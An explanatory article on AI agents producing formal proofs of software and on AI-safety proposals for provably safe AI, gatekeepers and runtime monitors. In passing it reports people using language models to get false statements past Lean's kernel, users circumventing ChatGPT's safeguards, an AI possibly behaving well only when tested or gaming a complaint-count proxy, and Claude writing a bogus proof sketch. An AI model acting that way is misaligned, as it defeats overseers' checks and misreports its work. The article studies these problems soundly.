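Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust into Lean, where the team proves it correct. According to the June 2026 talk from Lean, the engineers aren't limited to a subset of Rust that is easy to verify, and they keep adding optimizations for particular processors while the proofs adapt. Son Ho, who works on the project, said the team was "verifying code faster than we can write it."

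The seL4 proof, by contrast, took several times as long as the code. The talk doesn't explain what part language models play, but agents proved thousands of theorems with the same tools in the Aeneas project described earlier, so the models may account for much of the speed. Cryptographic code is also slow to write, which makes it easier for proofs to keep up.

SampCert, the verified differential-privacy library, is already used in AWS Clean Rooms, which lets companies analyze data together without showing it to each other. It has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. The proofs use Fourier analysis, which the team could take from Mathlib instead of developing it themselves. SampCert is also more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, a widely used alternative, at generating one common kind of noise. That speed gives developers a reason to switch even if they don't care about proofs, which is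 what de Moura's plan for the software stack needs.

### A blockchain that halts if a fee goes unpaid

Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes in detail how the company uses verification alongside code review by language models. The company works on Monad, an Ethereum-like blockchain that is fast partly because it agrees on the order of transactions before running them. As a result, Monad accepts each transaction based on balances from about three blocks earlier.

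Suppose Alice had 50 MON, the currency of the Monad blockchain, three blocks ago and has since spent it all. Monad would accept her next transaction because the old balance covers the fee, but she couldn't pay when the transaction ran, and the whole chain would stop. To prevent this, Monad reserves up to 10 MON of each balance for fees. The main theorem is that the sender of any accepted transaction can pay at least the fee when it runs.

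A hand-written Rocq proof about a model of the reserve rules took one engineer-month in July 2025. It assumes seven properties of the rest of the system without proving them. The company now thinks agents could do more than 95% of the proof and cut the time to under a week.

The team found its first bug while writing the model, before anyone had implemented the design. The draft rules checked only the balance of a transaction's sender. But Alice can authorize a program to act for her account, and a transaction from Bob can then trigger the program and empty her account. In June 2026, the company asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the same draft. Claude missed this bug but found another that may have been more subtle.

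A bug later got into the code because the theorem was only about the model. The company had recently merged a feature that changed what reading a balance meant, and the new reserve check didn't account for the change. The bug appeared only under certain timings and crashed one machine on the test network. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find it from the code in repeated trials. Given a formal specification of the function, Claude first wrote a bogus proof sketch, then found the bug when asked directly for a counterexample.

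As a result, the company's engineers now write the specification, ask an agent for counterexamples, fix the design and ask again. They attempt a proof only once the counterexamples stop, because agents can otherwise spend days trying to prove something false, as Spiwack's did. A specification can therefore be useful without a proof, for a small part of the effort.

The team verifies the C++ code itself with BRiCk, a framework from SkyLabs AI. BRiCk copies the structure of the C++ program into Rocq almost unchanged, which keeps the translation simple enough to trust. Conventional automation does most of the reasoning, and a language model usually supplies the loop invariants and similar ideas. BlueRock (2026) lists other production code that people have used such tools on, including device drivers and the NOVA microhypervisor, a small program that runs virtual machines.

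A BRiCk proof exposed a bug that would be hard to see by reading the code. A function read 64 bytes by starting in one 32-byte array and continuing into the next. The C++ standard doesn't allow this, even though the arrays are next to each other in memory, so a compiler may assume it never happens and produce wrong code. In a small example the company wrote to show the effect, the program returned 123 when the value in memory was 0. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the original bug even after a hint to look for this type of error, but it found a bug in a different function that nobody had proved correct.

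These trials don't show how proof compares with AI review in general. The company mostly tested the model on bugs that its verification work had already found, so the comparison favors verification. It also tested only a handful of bugs, as it admits. An earlier Claude model found another design bug only by attempting a proof, while Opus 4.8 found it from a plain review. Better models may therefore catch in review some of the bugs that now take a proof to find.

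Much of Monad remains unverified, including the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept, the database, the compiler for smart contracts, and the protocol by which the machines agree. An earlier proof showed that running transactions in parallel gives the same result as running them in order, but it covers only a simplified version of the code from February 2025. The company now aims to verify the entire program that executes transactions, which it did not think was feasible before agents improved.

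### Harmonic's move into C and chip design

Harmonic, a startup co-founded by Robinhood chief executive Vlad Tenev, built its Aristotle system to prove mathematical theorems. According to CNA, it announced on 27 October 2026 that Aristotle could also verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog. Researchers had recently used the system to find critical bugs in the programming language PHP.

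The announcement's main example comes from DIII-D, a US fusion laboratory. According to the lab, Aristotle recreated some of the software that controls its reactor in four hours, from a single paper and a 254-word prompt. That claim is about how quickly Aristotle wrote the software, and CNA's report doesn't say what it proved about it. The prompt is too short to specify much, so most of the specification would have to come from the paper, and an expert would have to check that Aristotle had interpreted the paper correctly.

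Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* (December 2025) reports a more measurable result, a score of 96.8% on VERINA, a benchmark of short programs in Lean. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) breaks this down into 160 statements proved and 23 disproved by counterexample. The percentage implies 189 tasks, so about one in eight of the benchmark's claims about its programs was false, and only six went unresolved. Finding that many errors in a published benchmark is useful in itself. But the result covers only short Lean programs, and C adds problems such as pointers and undefined behavior.

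### Protocol designs

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, often want to verify the design before the code. They usually write a TLA+ model that describes the system's possible states and the steps from one to another.

In a lock protocol, a server hands out a lock that only one client may hold at a time. The server sends the lock to a client in a message, and the client sends it back when done. A model checker can try every sequence of steps for three clients. To cover any number of clients, an engineer needs an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves.

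"No two clients hold the lock" is true of this system but isn't inductive. If Alice's computer held the lock while a message granting it to Bob's was on its way, the statement would be true until the message arrived, and then false. The system can never get into that state, but the statement alone doesn't rule it out. The stronger statement that the lock is always in exactly one place (the server, one client or one message) does rule it out. Every step moves the lock from one place to another, so this statement stays true, and it implies the original property.

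Finding the stronger statement takes insight, and it is the step people most want to automate. Ilya Sergey's group built Veil, a verifier inside Lean, for this kind of work. An engineer can use it to model-check a small version of a protocol, have a solver check that each step preserves an invariant, and write a Lean proof by hand where the solver fails. The group used Veil on Rabia, a protocol that uses random choices to help computers agree on an order of operations, and in doing so found the flaw, described above, in an earlier verification. De Moura reports that Claude Code can infer most invariants for simpler protocols.

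Sergey also used Claude on a harder project, proving in Lean that the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, is sound. According to the talk, the 39,000 lines took 27 working days, and he estimates that they would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but he had to supply new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

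Language models have had mixed results writing TLA+. Specula's agents wrote specifications of existing systems and used them to find real bugs, but the AI-written specifications that Hillel Wayne examined mostly stated obvious properties. For the lock server, an obvious property is that no two clients hold the lock at the same time. A subtler one is that a client that asks for the lock eventually gets it, even if another client crashes while holding it.

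In *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, a talk at QCon London, Wayne (2026) says that models of existing systems are easier to check than models of new designs. An engineer can test a model of an existing system by showing that it reproduces the system's past bugs, which is impossible for a new design. With an existing system, it is also easier to tell whether a failure is a real bug or a mistake in the model. Asked at the talk whether formal methods could reduce the errors of AI agents, Wayne replied that he had no idea.

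### How widely people use these tools

The best adoption figures are for Lean. According to Lean's June 2026 talk, its editor extension has more than 250,000 installations, 143,000 through Visual Studio Code's marketplace and 107,000 through Open VSX, which serves other editors. More than 9,000 GitHub repositories depend on Lean, and its industrial users include AWS, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Galois.

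The number of installations is more than 80 times Cook's guess of 3,000 specialists in automated reasoning, so interest in Lean clearly extends beyond those specialists. Spiwack wrote in September that formal proofs had become fashionable after half a century as an afterthought among programmers.

But the installation count includes people who opened Lean once as well as those who use it every day, and it may count a person with two editors twice. Many users are mathematicians or students, and Lean's mathematical library alone has more than 750 contributors. Neither the installation count nor the count of 9,000 repositories separates their work from software verification, and those repositories are a tiny share of the ones on GitHub. A list of companies shows that at least one team at each uses Lean, but not how much of the company's code it covers.

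Counts of solver calls have the opposite problem. AWS's solvers answer an enormous number of queries, but most of the people who benefit never see a specification, and the queries are about settings rather than programs. None of these figures measures how many teams block a code change when its proof fails, as they now do when a test fails. Without that number, we can't tell whether verification has become routine in software development.

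## How AI-safety proponents' forecasts differ in timing, scope and tasks

Some AI-safety researchers also expect AI to make formal proofs easy to produce, and they published that view before the practitioners made their forecasts in 2025 and 2026. They want a guarantee that an AI system, perhaps one more capable than the people who run it, won't cause serious harm, whereas Kleppmann or de Moura would be satisfied if a library did what its specification requires.

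### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

The most ambitious proposal comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. Max Tegmark later worked on the vericoding benchmark, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to eventually surpass the best humans at hacking, planning and manipulation. They consider it useful but insufficient to train such a system to behave well, partly because people can alter open models for malicious purposes. They would therefore put the safeguards in the software and hardware that the AI has to use:

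- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a given specification. George Necula proposed it in 1998.
- Provably compliant hardware meets a formal specification of its own. A graphics processor of this kind would run only proof-carrying code.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a device such as a drone or a DNA synthesizer acts.
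- A provable meta-contract restricts how people can create or change the contracts, for example through a defined voting procedure.

In one of their examples, a terrorist group trying to use AI to design and release a deadly virus would have to get past four checks. The AI that designs molecules would have to prove a design safe for humans before producing it. Data centers would not run an uncertified AI, the synthesizer would not make the DNA without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off.

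Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the claim that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. They add that a proof checker can be very small, citing one for the proof system Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python. In the summer of 2026, people used language models to get false statements past Lean's kernel, which weakens the first claim in practice. A software team checking its own proofs can tolerate an obscure kernel bug, but a checker that controls a hostile AI's access to a DNA synthesizer would have to withstand deliberate attack.

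They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they reason, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable enough AI may find out how. This reasoning holds for an idealized computer that the axioms describe completely, although the shortest proof could still be too long for anyone to find. For a drone in a city, the axioms are somebody's description of the city, which may be too crude to prove that a safe drone is safe, or may be wrong, so that a drone with a valid safety proof still crashes.

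Proof-carrying code involves four tasks: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving it correct. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought machine learning already beat people at discovery in many areas. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They thought the hard tasks were writing the code and the proof. Automated provers had improved from proving 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022, and they expected AI to soon prove properties of programs far faster than people could. That part of the forecast has held up well, but Dodds would say the specification is the hard task.

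### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a common structure to this proposal and several related ones. The paper has 17 authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
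- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and the specification is that the robot never touches a person while the robot is moving. A small program between the network and the motors caps the speed at 3 meters per second and brakes when the sensors report a person within 10 meters. In the world model, the robot takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 meters per second every second, so it stops within 2 seconds and 3.75 meters. People in the world model move at no more than 2 meters per second, so a person can cover at most 4 meters in that time. The gap shrinks by at most 7.75 meters, so the robot always stops in time.

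The proof concerns only the small program and the world model, so the network doesn't need to be interpretable. The world model allows a person to take any path at up to 2 meters per second, rather than predicting what they will do, and the proof covers all of these paths. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for human behavior because a model that predicted people accurately would amount to an AGI.

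The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong, even though the proof is still valid. A person running at 4 meters per second covers 8 meters while the robot is stopping, so the two can collide. They can also collide if the floor is wet or if the person steps out from behind a shelf 5 meters away.

A proof about a sorting function needs no world model, because its specification only relates the output to the input. Safety proponents need one because they care about what happens after the output leaves the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

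| Part | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification, 0 to 7 | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
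| Verifier, 0 to 10 | No quantitative guarantee | 5: automated testing that also looks at the AI's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

They count only verifiers at level 8 or above as giving strong guarantees. A machine-checked proof reaches level 9, even if it is too long for people to read.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI meets its specification for n steps. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

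(1 − ε)^n

The bound is 99.9% after 1,000 steps if ε is one in a million, but 37% after only 100 steps if ε is one in a hundred. Somebody has to estimate ε, mostly from observation. A capable AI may create situations that nobody has observed, which would make past observations a poor guide.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties because they think testing alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognize a test and behave well only during it.

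### Whether a neural network can become verified code

The safety proponents disagree about what to do with neural networks, whose behavior comes from learned numbers rather than readable instructions. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. They argue that networks have an advantage in learning algorithms but not in running them, because ordinary software can run a learned algorithm just as efficiently. The network could write what it has learned as code, or another AI could extract it by examining the network's internals, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

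In 2023 they worried that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could write down its own knowledge, which some researchers would consider too late. Tegmark is more hopeful in *Provably Safe AI* (2025). He conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent. Cats can't code, people can put a modest fraction of what they know into code, and an AI close to superintelligence could put in much more. People would then use the most powerful networks to discover algorithms and deploy only verified software.

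The evidence so far is a toy example. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated tool that studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the same algorithm. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly.

Addition has an exact specification. Tegmark and Omohundro say networks do better than any hand-written program at tasks including translation, image generation and conversation, but nobody has a formal specification of a good translation. Extraction could still make such a system easier to inspect, but there would be little to prove about it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker broadly favors verified tools but thinks it would be commercially uncompetitive to build them instead of generally capable AI.

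Dalrymple and colleagues would usually leave the network in place and check its outputs against a world model. They suggest that writing a readable world model may be easier than making a network's strategy readable, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. They say that only experience will show which is easier in a given field.

### How ARIA's programme changed

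The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this kind of work since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, directed it. He originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which lets the AI's output through only after verification.

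In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to build specialized AI for the task. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

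Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and she now aims to make society more resilient instead. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million for specialized AI into open-source tools that help fleets of agents write models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use the same AI without one.

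The existing projects on physical systems continued to their planned end. In one, the startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory projects as closed, including one on learning theory for AI safety, while one on certifying AI agents in the world remains active. In September 2026 the agency opened a rolling call for cybersecurity proposals. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says applicants will get an answer by 30 November, but that a review round may end with no awards.

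The programme, which ends in late 2027, now closely resembles what practitioners do. Ammann still wants to reach power grids, medical devices and climate models later, but her plan includes no results for them.

### Timing

Safety proponents need proofs about dangerous AI before it arrives, while practitioners have no such deadline. If Kleppmann's forecast comes true five years late, companies will have shipped more bugs in the meantime, but proofs that arrive after dangerous AI may be useless for the safety proponents' purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro cited forecasts that put AGI in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, and hoped that AI able to verify code without help would be available soon.

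They also depend on AI to meet the deadline, because people alone could not produce proofs at the scale they want. The AI therefore has to be able to write the proofs before it is capable enough to be dangerous. To solve this, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a prover that knows little beyond mathematics and computer science. It would interact with a proof checker and take no actions that affect the real world. They thought such a system might be feasible "in the coming years".

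Proof automation arrived roughly on that schedule, but the agents that verified curve25519-dalek and ported CompCert run on general-purpose models that also write ordinary software. Dodds had predicted this when he wrote of a "bitter lesson" for specialized tools. It helped practitioners, who wanted proofs to take less work and don't mind what else the model can do. Safety proponents got the same benefit, but without the isolation that was supposed to make the prover safe.

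The kernel partly makes up for this because it rejects bad proofs from any source. But Ammann concedes that AI's usefulness still depends on how reliable it is and whether it acts as its users intend. She asks whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain steerable through 2030. This question matters more for her programme than for a software team, probably because she also wants AI to help write the world models, and no kernel can check whether those models match the real world.

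Practitioners mostly extrapolate from what coding agents do now. Dodds, for example, relied on METR's measurements of task length, and Cook on what his own group was already doing. Safety proponents start from what a dangerous future AI would require and work backward. Practitioners can therefore test their forecasts on the next library they verify, but much of what safety proponents predict depends on systems that don't exist yet.

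### Scope and Dickson's objections

Dalrymple and colleagues list eight problems their approach might solve. Two of them, translating code between languages and replacing buggy old software with verified versions, would fit in de Moura's essay. The others include household robots, medical diagnosis, screening DNA orders and stabilizing the climate. These need a model of the human body or the atmosphere, and a definition of harm.

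They acknowledge that harm is hard to define and that stand-ins for it can fail. For example, the number of complaints may be a good guide to how much harm an assistant does until an AI tries to reduce that number, perhaps by making complaints harder to file. But a wider scope can make the specification easier. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in every image, but it is much easier to specify that a car must not hit one.

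Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* criticizes both papers in detail. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has ever had a proof about how an engineered system will behave in the physical world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its onboard software, but they had no proof that it would land. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the rest in place. He also points out that companies have spent heavily on driverless cars but have no proof that the cars won't crash.

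This is a good reason to doubt that such proofs are close, but it partly misdescribes the 2024 proposal. Dickson says its supporters believe in guarantees of zero failures, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on the probability of failure, and their guarantees hold only relative to a world model. They recommend monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a backup if the world stops matching the model. Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write that compliance can make a violation "provably physically impossible".

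Dickson's strongest objection is about complexity. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he says, someone would have to simulate a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* puts the gap at something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though that number isn't meant literally.

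One commenter on Dickson's post replies that he is arguing against a harder task than the one proposed. The 2024 paper suggests synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", and a machine can compare an order with a list of known pathogens without simulating a human body. The commenter is right about that passage, but another passage of the paper proposes a bound on the risk of any given sequence. A list of known pathogens also would not stop a terrorist whose AI has designed a new one.

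Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data that precise models need as a starting point. In 2024, Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A proof can sometimes avoid this problem. The warehouse robot's world model needs a limit on how fast people move but no information about their brains, because it is acceptable for the robot to stop for everyone within 10 meters. A worst-case model for a chatbot would have to allow for everything a reader might do with an answer, so nearly any answer could count as dangerous.

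Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but he sees little sign that it will help enough with models of physics and biology. Experts have already put millions of hours into such models, so he thinks even an AI as good as a human expert might not make much difference in the near term. The record up to late 2026 fits his view, because agents have made great progress on proofs and none of the projects described here has produced a comparable advance in modeling people or organisms. In a reply under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He expects far more powerful adversaries and far more mathematically capable AI over the next decade. Those expectations are a reason to try, but they don't show that the models will be accurate enough.

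Dickson questions how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer can't confirm that every transistor in a DNA synthesizer matches the design in its proof, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which system is answering. He concludes that such guarantees would need constant physical inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. Ammann treats the problem as open and lists techniques that might help if researchers can adapt them. Confirming that a proof matches the software is much easier for someone who installs a verified open-source library, because they can check the proof and compile the code themselves.

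Omohundro extends the same reasoning to society, arguing that makers of self-driving cars will have to supply machine-checkable certificates for everything from the chips to the cars' social effects. His reason is that someone could hire several cars and block a road with them, even if each car drove safely.

### Which tasks each group expects AI to do

The two groups agree most about proof search and least about tasks that involve the world outside the computer.

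| Task | Safety proponents expect | Practitioners expect | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Full automation, which their plans require | Automation, according to Dodds, Kleppmann, Barrett and Sergey | Strong for cryptographic libraries and other well-specified code |
| Program synthesis | AI writes the code and the proof together | The same, though Spiwack doubts that it pays | Good on short functions, thin for whole applications |
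| Invariants | AI finds them, including for physical systems | AI finds most of them | Good for simpler protocols, uneven for harder programs |
| Specifications | People decide, and AI proposes and criticizes | AI drafts and people review, though Dodds doubts most systems can have one | Good on short problems, weak when meaning is disputed |
| World models | AI writes many of them, and people audit them | Little beyond models of hardware, languages and protocols | Research projects and prototypes |
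| Neural networks | Replacement by extracted code, or checks on their outputs | They treat the network as an untrusted author of code | A toy extraction and early research |
| Agent guardrails | A proof before each dangerous action | Formal rules that software outside the model enforces | In commercial use for narrow permissions |

Invariants and world models are more closely related than they appear in the table. Ammann wants AI to train "neural certificates" for physical systems, such as a power grid that a neural network controls. Such a certificate assigns a number to each state of the system. If the number always falls as the system changes state, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, the system must settle. The certificate does for the system what an invariant does for a loop, and both are much easier to check than to find.

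*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA's CLARA programme will combine machine learning with automated reasoning much more tightly than current products do. DARPA was still inviting proposals in February 2026.

Guardrails on AI agents are the closest thing companies already use to the gatekeeper that safety proponents describe. AWS's Cedar policies, for example, sit outside the model, as a provable contract would. A Cedar policy can stop an agent from reading a file, but it can't establish that a permitted email won't mislead its recipient.

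*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that runtime monitoring, which checks each action as the agent takes it, is the most mature approach. It is the only approach with a demonstrated production deployment, but its guarantees cover a single step or a few steps ahead. Like Newcomb and Ochoa's review, the survey finds that translations into formal rules often have correct syntax but the wrong meaning.

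The survey gives most weight to a single study of agents that carry out transactions. In that study, a monitor intercepted most unsafe actions, but the results were still not reliably safe. Suppose an agent changes a customer's flight by cancelling the old ticket and then buying a new one. If the monitor blocks the purchase because it exceeds a spending limit, the customer has no ticket. To prevent this, the rules have to cover the whole transaction, which takes a larger specification and a model of what each step does.

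### Where the two groups meet

AI-safety proponents and verification practitioners both want verified infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research on AI security, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It covers the systems developers use to train and run AI as well as AI itself, because an AI agent might attack the environment it runs in. The agenda predicts that coding agents will make it practical for the first time to verify many infrastructure components, and de Moura expects the same.

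*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* comes closest to the stack of verified software and hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. In it, a formal-methods specialist reports using AI agents on consumer subscriptions to build a system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with some degree of verification at each layer. The specialist doesn't claim that others could repeat this, and nobody else has reported doing so. Companies are working on separate layers. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions SF-Tensor, which is formalizing the low-level language of Nvidia's graphics processors in Lean to prove programs for those chips correct. Such proofs could show that a neural network's arithmetic is right, but not that its answers are harmless.

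Kathleen Fisher has worked in both camps. She founded DARPA's HACMS programme, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. At a DARPA meeting in June 2025, she told defense companies that formal methods were "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). Five months later ARIA named her its next chief executive (Times Higher Education, *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*). When Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as the revised programme's first demonstration, he cited HACMS as proof that verified software can be made meaningfully secure.

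Clark Barrett co-wrote the 2024 paper with 16 others and co-founded &Truth, which sells the part of that vision with the best evidence behind it. The company's announced plans concern software, and its forecast of proofs in hours doesn't extend to robots or medicine.

Tegmark's group has also taken on a practitioner's project. In November 2025 Tegmark said the group was verifying Signal, which would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". A year later Google DeepMind announced its own proof about Signal's protocol library. That proof doesn't cover the rest of the app, such as its screens or how it stores messages on a phone.
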